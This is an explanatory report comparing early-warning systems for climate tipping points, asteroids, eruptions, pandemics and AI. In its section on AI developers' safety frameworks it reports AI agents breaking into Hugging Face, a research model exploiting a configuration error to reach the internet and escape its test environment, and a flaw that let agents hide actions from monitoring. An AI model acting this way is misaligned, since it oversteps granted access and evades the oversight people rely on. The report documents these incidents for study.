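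METR's study of Anthropic shows the value of access and its limits. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if the company's unreleased models are included. Someone who watched only public models could reasonably have concluded that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. Anthropic finished training three stronger internal models between July and October, so public tests may trail the most advanced systems by months.

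Readers of METR's report can't check its main conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for moving faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The risk of speeding up other developers partly justifies withholding the evidence from the public, but Anthropic could still show it in confidence to a second group of reviewers or to a government.

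METR also depends on the cooperation of the companies it evaluates. It relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models and free use of them, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It could examine Anthropic's data because Anthropic invited it, and a company with worse figures could decline to invite anyone. OpenAI argues that governments should require developers to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. A legal requirement would cover the companies least willing to volunteer, though someone independent would still have to check what they reported.

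## What warns of climate tipping points, asteroids and eruptions?

Outsiders studying AI depend on developers for much of their data, while researchers who study the climate, asteroids and volcanoes can mostly collect their own. But the warnings these researchers can give differ greatly. Astronomers can often predict an asteroid's path decades ahead. Climate scientists may be able to tell that an ocean current is becoming less stable without knowing when it will collapse, and volcanologists may have only weeks between the first tremors and an eruption.

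### Why estimates of extinction from climate change are low

Warming kills people through heat, hunger, storms, disease and perhaps war. To cause extinction directly, it would have to make every inhabited region unlivable, which would take both very high emissions and a climate that responds strongly to them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explains why both conditions now look less likely than when he put the existential risk from warming at one in a thousand.

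Many of the most dire predictions assume RCP8.5, the highest of four standard scenarios for greenhouse gases. Ord thinks emissions are heading between the lowest two. Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It would be about 1.2°C without feedbacks such as extra water vapour and changes in cloud. For four decades, scientists could say only that it was probably between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. In its latest assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C, with a 95% chance that sensitivity is below 5°C.

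The main challenge to this reassurance is *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which argues that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes. It cites the same IPCC assessment for an 18% chance that sensitivity is above 4.5°C. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's figure, because together they imply a 13% chance that sensitivity is between 4.5°C and 5°C. But the paper also points to feedbacks that models often leave out. In one simulation, low clouds that shade the oceans broke up at very high levels of carbon dioxide, adding about 8°C of warming.

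Kemp and colleagues argue more broadly that climate change could be catastrophic even without extreme temperatures. It might start wars, help diseases spread, or cause failures in several systems at once. For example, the yearly chance that the four largest maize-producing regions lose more than a tenth of their crop rises from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C. Recovering from another disaster, such as a nuclear war, would also be harder in a hotter world. The researchers call this a latent risk because it does little harm until the other disaster happens.

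Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) reply in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that extreme scenarios already get too much attention. RCP8.5 and its successor account for about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts, although many researchers now consider them implausible. A more realistic high-emissions path leads to between 2.1°C and 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Economic studies estimate that this much warming would cause damage worth roughly 2% to 15% of world output, and average incomes would still more than double in most countries.

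In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues answer that emissions are only one of five layers of risk, along with the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it in all five would be 0.99^5, or about 95%, leaving a risk of about 5%.

That calculation only weakly supports a high estimate. The 99% is an assumption, and using 99.9% instead would give a risk of only 0.5%. The layers are also mostly stages of one process, so a bad result in one needn't be catastrophic by itself. For example, strong warming kills far fewer people if societies are robust. Kemp and colleagues make a stronger case when they say that nobody has studied the combinations well enough to give a good number. They wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change, though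 they concede in another reply that the panel is slow and that its need for consensus makes it poorly suited to extreme risks.

Climate change appears to matter more at lower death tolls. The forecasting group Samotsvety gives a 2.5% chance that it will cause a million deaths in a single year. One of the group's forecasters noted that the World Health Organization expects 250,000 additional deaths a year by 2050. Reaching a million would probably also take a sudden shock, such as the failure of several harvests.

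### Critical slowing down

Some parts of the climate may have tipping points, levels of stress beyond which a system shifts to a different state and doesn't easily return. A system's average readings can stay nearly normal until it tips, but its response to small disturbances can change earlier.

As a system approaches many kinds of tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. The system behaves like a marble in a bowl that is getting shallower. After each nudge, the marble rolls farther and takes longer to settle.

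A simple model shows what this does to a series of yearly readings. If x(t) is the distance from normal in year t, then

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + noise

The noise is that year's random weather, and a is the share of any disturbance that remains a year later. After five years, 3% of a disturbance is left if a is 0.5, and 59% if a is 0.9. Successive readings therefore resemble each other more as a rises. Statisticians call this resemblance lag-1 autocorrelation, and in this model it equals a.

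The readings also spread out more, because each new disturbance arrives before the old ones have faded. If the noise has variance s², the variance V of the readings must satisfy V = a²V + s², so

V = s² ÷ (1 − a²)

V rises from 1.33s² when a is 0.5 to 5.26s² when a is 0.9, nearly four times as much, even though the weather disturbances are no larger. When a reaches 1, disturbances never fade and the formula gives no finite value.

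Either measure can mislead. Rougher weather raises the variance even when the system has not become less stable, and doubling the size of the noise would quadruple the variance. Researchers therefore look for a rise in both measures, although the two are not independent evidence because they come from the same readings.

Long records are also essential. If the true value of a is 0.5, an estimate from 50 yearly readings could easily fall anywhere between about 0.26 and 0.74. Monthly readings add less information than one might expect, because neighbouring months tend to have similar values. A 150-year record contains only three separate 50-year periods in which to look for a trend.

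### When will the Atlantic circulation tip?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north at the surface. There the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and melting ice dilute the northern water, making it lighter and less likely to sink. This weakens the circulation, which then brings less salt north and weakens further. A collapse would sharply cool northern Europe and shift tropical rains that very large numbers of people depend on for food.

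In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in for the circulation's strength, and found that both variance and autocorrelation had risen. Assuming that the circulation was moving at a steady pace towards a single tipping point, they estimated that it would get there around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Two years earlier, the IPCC had judged with medium confidence that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100.

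The data are the easiest part to criticise. Continuous measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so the calculation relies on the temperature south of Greenland, which also depends on winds, clouds and air pollution. Ships took few readings in the nineteenth century, and filling the gaps smooths the early record. Later decades can therefore look more variable just because more ships were measuring. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation in 2024 with other temperature records and other ways of filling the gaps, and got dates from 2050 to 8065.

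The Atlantic overturning circulation may also have more than one tipping point, rather than the single one assumed. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, modelled a circulation in which water stops sinking in one region and later in another. Different measurements of the same system showed different trends, because the standard pattern appeared only very close to each tipping point. An observer could hardly tell from these signals whether a partial or a full collapse was coming, or when.

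A system can also tip because conditions change too fast for it to adjust, even if it could have coped with the same change spread over centuries. This kind of tipping matters for the climate because greenhouse gases are increasing quickly. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) tested the usual warning signals on it in a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. Variance tended to rise even in runs where the circulation survived, so the signals gave false alarms.

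Recent results disagree about how close the danger is.

- *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title.
- *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) notes that climate models share a bias, and that correcting it suggests the real circulation may be nearer to a threshold than the average model is.
- *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) used machine learning on temperature and salinity and also predicted a transition before mid-century.
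- *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) finds no sign that the circulation has weakened so far.

The machine-learning forecast adds less support than it seems to, because it relies on ocean data similar to those behind the 2023 forecast. The absence of past weakening does not rule out a collapse, since a system can lose stability before its average strength falls. But it removes one reason for alarm and raises further doubt about using surface temperatures to represent the current.

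A signal based on how the current works would be more convincing than statistics alone. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) proposes measuring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. In the model behind the proposal, this quantity reached a minimum about 25 years before the collapse. That would be enough time to prepare farms and food stocks, but perhaps not to prevent the collapse by cutting emissions. Nobody has been able to test this signal, or the others, on a modern collapse. Some evidence of slowing down before abrupt warmings in the last ice age suggests that the general approach is sound, but it can't show when a collapse would happen.

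The evidence supports treating a collapse this century as a serious possibility, but not predicting the year. The chance of a global catastrophe is a separate estimate, because it would also depend on how well farming and trade adapted to a collapse.

### Finding asteroids before they hit

Asteroid paths are much easier to predict, and the main task is finding the asteroids. Their paths depend almost entirely on gravity, so once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well, they can calculate where it will be for a century or so.

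| Diameter | Average interval between impacts | Possible effect | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 50 to 100 years | Injuries from broken glass | Almost none |
| 50 to 60 m | 300 to 1,000 years | Destruction of a city | Few |
| 140 m | About 20,000 years | Devastation of a region | Fewer than half |
| 1 to 10 km | About 600,000 years | Worldwide crop failure | About 95% |
| Over 10 km | About 150 million years | Mass extinction | Nearly all |

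The intervals for the two largest sizes come from Ord's book, and those for the smaller ones are rougher. In 2013, an object about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, injuring about 1,500 people. Nobody detected it beforehand because it came from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground can't look.

Surveys have lowered the estimated risk of an asteroid impact. Asteroids 1 to 10 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every 600,000 years, which is a risk of 1 in 6,000 per century. Astronomers have found about 95% of them, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth this century. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5% and is about 1 in 120,000. No other hazard has an estimate with such direct support. Surveys might give only months or a few years of warning for long-period comets, because these arrive from the outer solar system.

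Most of the remaining danger is from small asteroids. Samotsvety put the chance of an asteroid causing a million deaths at 0.02% per decade. Half of that comes from objects like the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908. The group assumed one such impact every 300 years and a 0.3% chance of it hitting a dense enough city, which gives 0.01% per decade. The other half comes from asteroids around 100 metres across, after allowing for some being deflected.

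### The case of 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the 60-metre asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. Its probability of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose to 3.1% in February 2025. Further observations ruled out that impact later that month, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*.

As measurements improve, the estimated chance of an asteroid impact usually rises and then collapses, even when no one has made a mistake. Early observations leave a long line of possible positions for the asteroid on the day it crosses the Earth's path. Suppose the line is 400,000 kilometres long and every point on it is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is about 3.2%. Better observations might then halve the line. The chance doubles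 to 6.4% if the Earth is still on the line and drops to zero otherwise.

The probability can therefore keep rising until it suddenly drops to zero. Among 100 asteroids that each have a true 1% chance of impact, as many as 33 could reach 3% at some point, and on average one would hit. Officials who explained this in advance would find it easier to keep the public's trust when the probability fell.

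Asteroid 2024 YR4 prompted the first threat notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories working under a United Nations mandate (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*). The network issues a notice when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It had set this threshold in advance, so nobody had to decide during the scare whether a 1% chance was high enough to justify a warning.

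Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032, and the debris could have endangered satellites. It had faded from view, and astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see it again. But the James Webb Space Telescope observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was fainter than any near-Earth object previously detected. The new data cut the uncertainty in its 2032 position by a factor of more than 30, according to *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact*. It will miss the centre of the Moon by 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) adds that the team ruled out any collision with the Earth for the next 100 years.

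Nearly eight years' notice might have been enough to attempt a deflection and would certainly have been enough to evacuate a city. But if the asteroid had been on course to hit the Earth in December 2024, there would have been no warning. NASA plans to launch the NEO Surveyor space telescope in 2027, partly to find asteroids that approach from closer to the Sun's direction.

### How often do the largest eruptions happen?

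Geologists estimate the risk of a super-eruption from past eruptions. A super-eruption throws out at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) put the average interval at 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000. Earlier estimates ranged from 50,000 to 700,000 years, according to Inquirer's *Volcanic 'super-eruptions' more frequent than thought*. An average interval of 17,000 years implies a chance of about 0.6% per century.

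The estimate changed because Rougier and colleagues allowed more carefully for eruptions missing from the record and for rounding in their recorded sizes. *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* finds that under-reporting was high even in recent geological time, from about 12,000 years ago until about the year 1, and declined after that.

More frequent super-eruptions don't raise the risk of extinction by the same factor. At a rate of one every 17,000 years, humanity would already have lived through about a dozen, including Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. If we survived that many, each must be less deadly than people feared. At that rate, Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 risk per century from supervolcanoes means that about one super-eruption in 60 would be an existential catastrophe.

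The effect of an eruption on climate is also uncertain. Its sulphur forms tiny droplets high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight, and the cooling depends heavily on the droplets' size, which leaves no trace in the rocks. *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, a forum post, relied on one modelling paper to put the yearly risk of extinction at about three in 100 trillion. A volcanologist who commented on the post agreed that the risk from eruptions alone was extremely low, but objected that another paper would give a completely different picture. When an estimate is that small, nearly all the real risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

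Baum (2022) argues in *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks* that the danger to modern civilisation may be greater than humanity's long survival suggests, because modern civilisation depends on global trade in grain and prehistoric hunters didn't. Somewhat smaller eruptions matter more for this kind of harm because they are much more common. Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815 and ruined harvests in Europe and North America the next year. Eruptions of that size happen every 500 to 1,000 years, so the chance of one in a century is between 10% and 18%.

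Samotsvety's estimate for eruptions still relies heavily on judgement. Its most detailed calculation gave a 0.09–0.48% chance per decade of a million deaths, mostly from worldwide disruption after a Tambora-sized eruption. The forecasters then used their judgement to widen this range to 0.2–2%, so their headline estimate of 1% is about twice the top of the calculated range.

### Tremors and rising ground

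Rising magma cracks rock, which causes small earthquakes. It also pushes up the ground, which satellites can measure, and releases gas. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had its first steam explosions in April 1991, ten weeks before the main eruption in June. This gave scientists time to install instruments and officials time to evacuate tens of thousands of people.

Tremors and ground uplift often occur without an eruption. Between 1982 and 1984, the ground at Campi Flegrei, a large volcano near Naples, rose by nearly two metres. The authorities moved about 40,000 people out of the town of Pozzuoli, but no eruption followed. These signs help scientists decide where to monitor, but they are much less reliable for predicting whether an eruption will happen and how large it will be.

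Nobody has observed the lead-up to a super-eruption, so the lead time is unknown. Crystals from some very large eruptions suggest that magma was still collecting decades or centuries beforehand, so a long period of unrest might come first. But such volcanoes can also show unrest for centuries without erupting.

Many volcanoes have no instruments nearby, and those with the least monitoring are often in poorer countries or under the sea. Researchers at Birmingham and Cambridge warned that governments were investing too little in monitoring and preparation (SciTechDaily, 2022). Asteroid defence gets hundreds of millions of dollars a year, yet *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (2004) found that eruptions are considerably more frequent than impacts of similar energy over periods shorter than 100,000 years.

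Nobody can yet prevent an eruption, so a warning can only help reduce the harm. A few weeks' warning is enough to evacuate a city but not to stockpile food for the world. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Supervolcanic eruption overview extract from Global Catastrophic Risk report 2022* (2023) recommends stockpiling food and developing in advance foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms and bacteria. The eruption would itself give some warning of famine, because the cooling would do most of its damage in later growing seasons, leaving governments perhaps several months to ration grain and change what farmers planted.

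### Better warning, smaller risk

The estimates in the table are rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that Ord meant his estimates to show only the right order of magnitude.

| | Climate change | Large eruptions | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a million deaths in one of the next ten years (Samotsvety) | 2.5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Existential risk over a century (Ord) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
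| Typical warning | Decades for gradual warming, unknown for tipping points | Weeks to months, unknown for super-eruptions | Years to decades if found, otherwise little or none |

Both sets of estimates rank climate change first, eruptions second and asteroids last. Warning is best for asteroids, because astronomers can predict the day a particular object will hit. Climate change comes second, because scientists can measure its causes and project gradual warming decades ahead but can't date a tipping point. Warning is worst for eruptions, because the signs are brief, often false and, for the largest eruptions, untested.

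Asteroids are at opposite ends of the two rankings partly because the search for them has been successful. Each large asteroid that astronomers find and rule out as a threat lowers the estimated risk, whereas finding a restless volcano or a weakening ocean current usually raises it.

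## When a warning comes, does anyone act?

The warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 was easy to handle because astronomers had years to wait for better data and waiting did no harm. With most warnings, people must decide while the evidence is still poor.

### Acting on a 1% chance

A precaution is worth taking if

probability of the disaster × loss the precaution would avoid > cost of the precaution

Suppose health officials think there is a 1% chance that a new virus abroad will cause an epidemic costing their country $500 billion. The table applies the rule to three possible steps, using invented figures.

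| Step | Cost | Loss avoided if the epidemic comes | Average saving at 1% | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare tests and hospital supplies | $0.2 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.4% |
| Quarantine travellers from the affected region | $5 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 5% |
| Close schools and most businesses for a month | $100 billion | $300 billion | $3 billion | 33% |

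The last column divides the cost of each step by the loss it would avoid, which gives the probability above which the step is worth taking. At the current 1%, officials should prepare tests and supplies. They can then quarantine travellers if the probability passes 5%, and close schools and businesses if it passes 33%. Strictly, the loss avoided by each step should include only what the earlier steps would not already prevent.

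The rule compares acting with never acting, but officials can often wait and learn more. Waiting makes sense if better evidence will arrive soon and the delay does little harm. In an epidemic, delay does a lot of harm because infections keep multiplying.

In 1976 the US government acted too early on a warning of an influenza epidemic that never came. A new strain had infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them, and President Ford's administration decided to make a vaccine and give it to the whole country. More than 40 million people had received it by December, when officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness in roughly one person in 100,000. Making the vaccine was a sensible response to a small probability of an epidemic, but the government could have stored it until the virus started to spread.

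### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is an indicator level, set in advance, at which a specified action is to be taken. When a warning arrives, the losses from acting are immediate and the evidence is usually ambiguous, so anyone who would bear those losses can find a reason to wait. People who set the level beforehand don't yet have a particular decision to defend.

New York City acted on a warning threshold in 2020 but soon abandoned it. The city had said it would close its schools if 3% of coronavirus tests came back positive over seven days. The rate reached 3% on 18 November, and the schools closed the next day. On 29 November, the mayor announced that primary schools would reopen and dropped the threshold. He had a reasonable argument, since tests in schools were finding far fewer infections than tests across the city. But an official who wants to avoid a disruptive closure will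 also have an argument, and parents may struggle to tell whether he is correcting a bad threshold or making an excuse.

Triggers can also be gamed. A government that must close businesses when reported cases reach a certain number can delay the closure by testing fewer people.

False alarms are a further problem, because most warnings of a rare disaster will be false even when the indicator is good. After several expensive responses to false alarms, people will be slow to fund another. Telling them the expected rate of false alarms beforehand may help, but keeping the first response low-cost probably helps more.

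### The warnings about Covid-19

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30–31 December 2019 | A notice about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan leaks online, the World Health Organization (WHO) learns of the cases, and Taiwan starts checking passengers from Wuhan |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese researchers publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people |
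| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international public health emergency |
| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 13 March | The United States declares a national emergency |
| 23 March | The United Kingdom announces a lockdown |

The declaration of 30 January was the highest alarm the WHO could legally raise. At the time, the WHO knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China. Italy's national lockdown came 39 days later and Britain's 53 days later. In its 2021 report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, an independent panel that reviewed the response called February 2020 "a lost month" and thought the WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier.

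A week mattered less than what governments did afterwards. A country with a handful of cases would have struggled to justify a national lockdown on 30 January, but it could have justified preparing to test people. South Korea approved its first commercial test on 4 February. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits that month and largely restricted testing to people with a link to China or to a known case, so the virus could spread undetected among other people.

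Governments could ignore the recommendations that came with the WHO's alarm, so raising it didn't guarantee any particular action. The WHO also had to either declare an emergency or not, with no level in between. When its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, members disagreed about whether to declare one and asked the organisation to consider an intermediate level. Amended rules that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level instead, the "pandemic emergency". The WHO's recommendations are still not binding.

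### AI developers' thresholds

Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which apply the same idea to AI. A company names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it will have in place if a model acquires that capability. In the strictest form, the company promises to stop development or release until the safeguards are ready.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

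The low scores matter most in the parts of the documents that should trigger action. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps like pausing development. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own framework. That is a small sum for these companies, and the law also gives them a reason to keep their promises vague.

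OpenAI's framework has two main levels. In the 2025 version, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company paused some of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) links this change to a model's escape from its test environment.

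According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. The Critical threshold affected how OpenAI developed and released Astra, but delayed the release by weeks at most.

The next pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training restarted 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had used AI agents to attack its own defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents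 found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, and that OpenAI now trains these models without internet access.

That is a substantial change, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

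### Anthropic's missing pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, but critics can object that every company can reason this way. Stelling and colleagues had already found several companies measuring their risk against their competitors', and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

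In November Anthropic reached one of its remaining thresholds, the one for AI research done by AI. The threshold is met if capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic reported this in documents for its stock market listing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

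It is hard to say when the company crossed the threshold. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, and the gap between that and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's own estimate from the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

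Relying on expectations gives earlier warning, since test scores improve only after the research behind them is finished. But it makes the decision harder to check, and Anthropic has kept some of the relevant forecasts private.

The measures Zinner lists for this threshold all stop short of halting training. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research and more thorough tests of its models' alignment. It aimed, too, to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal for its biological weapons safeguards in October, nearly three months early. A threshold can give people a reason to prepare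 even before anyone reaches it.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) instead describes a six-week delay to a model's release. Amodei also described separate delays to releases and to internal use, so CyberScoop may have combined the delays.

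Six weeks is a significant delay when the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation he wants, but still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic therefore delayed its training nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, but it could have chosen not to, and in January it can decide for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

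Because of the thresholds, companies tested for particular dangers, announced what they found and prepared safeguards earlier than they might have. But the companies still decided whether to train or release a model. Amodei now wants regulators to be able to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. A company would then be unable to waive the consequences of crossing a threshold it had set.

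### Who is watching?

Sentinel, a small non-profit group, looks for early signs of any global catastrophe. Its software collects millions of news items a week, language models pick out the most relevant, and experienced forecasters discuss them. The group publishes the results in a weekly newsletter, often with probabilities. In a November 2025 issue, for example, the forecasters estimated a 2.2% chance that the United States would test a nuclear explosive before 2027, with individual estimates from 1% to 5%.

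The group originally recruited its forecasters from Samotsvety and concentrated on unexpected dangers. Samotsvety's 2024 estimates complicated that choice by putting war slightly above unexpected dangers. The author was struck by how little attention people worried about catastrophes gave to war.

Sentinel also planned to act on its own warnings. The *Sentinel funding memo* describes a reserve team of ten that would alert people who could help, gather data, and build websites or cyber defences. The forecasters would call on this team when they judged the risk high enough, which leaves more room for hesitation than a fixed threshold would. The group's website now describes the team as "somewhat inactive" and suggests that it still needs a leader.

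Sentinel names the Famine Early Warning Systems Network as one of its models. The US government set it up in 1985, after famine in Ethiopia. The network tracks rainfall, harvests, food prices and conflict in about 30 countries, and projects hunger months ahead. Its website went offline for several months in 2025 when the government froze foreign aid, so even an established warning system can disappear if its funder withdraws support.

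In September 2026 the United States and China announced the newest arrangement, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's one-sentence description of the channel. Neither description defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. On 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

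When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days later, Xi called for more communication about AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement included this. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

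| Watcher | What it follows | How often it reports | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | News about any global risk | Weekly | Nobody |
| WHO | Outbreaks | As they happen | Nobody, though governments must report a serious outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it |
| Famine Early Warning Systems Network | Hunger and its causes | Monthly | Nobody |
| US–China AI channel | Incidents that either government reports | As they happen, once it is working | No published duty |

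A channel is also useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The most dependable responses tend to be automatic, which is possible because a false alarm does so little harm. Japan's bullet trains, for instance, brake when instruments along the line and coast detect an earthquake, and an unnecessary stop only delays the passengers.

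### Do smaller disasters prompt protection?

Some of the experts who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely expect smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting. Smaller disasters have had this effect before. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a disease related to Covid-19, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then changed the law to let it approve tests quickly in an emergency, which is how it had a Covid-19 test ready by early February 2020.

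The Famine Early Warning Systems Network began warning of a crisis in Somalia in 2010, but most of the aid came after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011, and about 260,000 people died. When forecasters gave a similar warning in 2017, donors responded much sooner and the country avoided famine.

But people can also draw the opposite lesson, especially when a danger turns out to be milder than they feared. France bought 94 million doses of vaccine for the 2009 influenza pandemic but used only a small fraction, and the health minister was widely mocked. The state's stock of surgical masks then fell from about a billion to little more than 100 million by early 2020, partly because officials had shifted responsibility for masks to employers, so the false alarm may not have been the main cause. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had seen damage to the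 seals on shuttle booster rockets after several flights. Managers came to treat the damage as acceptable because those flights had landed safely.

South Korea and Somalia had suffered deaths whose causes were obvious and affordable to address. France had mostly lost money, and NASA had suffered no harm. This suggests that near misses, which researchers value as evidence, do little to motivate action, and that people protect themselves mainly against a repeat of the last disaster.

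The AI incidents of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. After OpenAI's agents escaped through internet connections, the company removed those connections. The incidents have not yet led to a US law that would let anyone outside a company halt its training. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he expects deadly mistakes by military AI to recur until a catastrophic one forces people to reconsider. He would rather researchers work out beforehand how such mistakes could start or prolong a war.

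President Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI. But voters' hostility to AI helped shape the November midterm elections. CyberScoop reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had promised to make AI regulation a priority for the party's new majority. Any bill would still have to pass the Senate, and it would need either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
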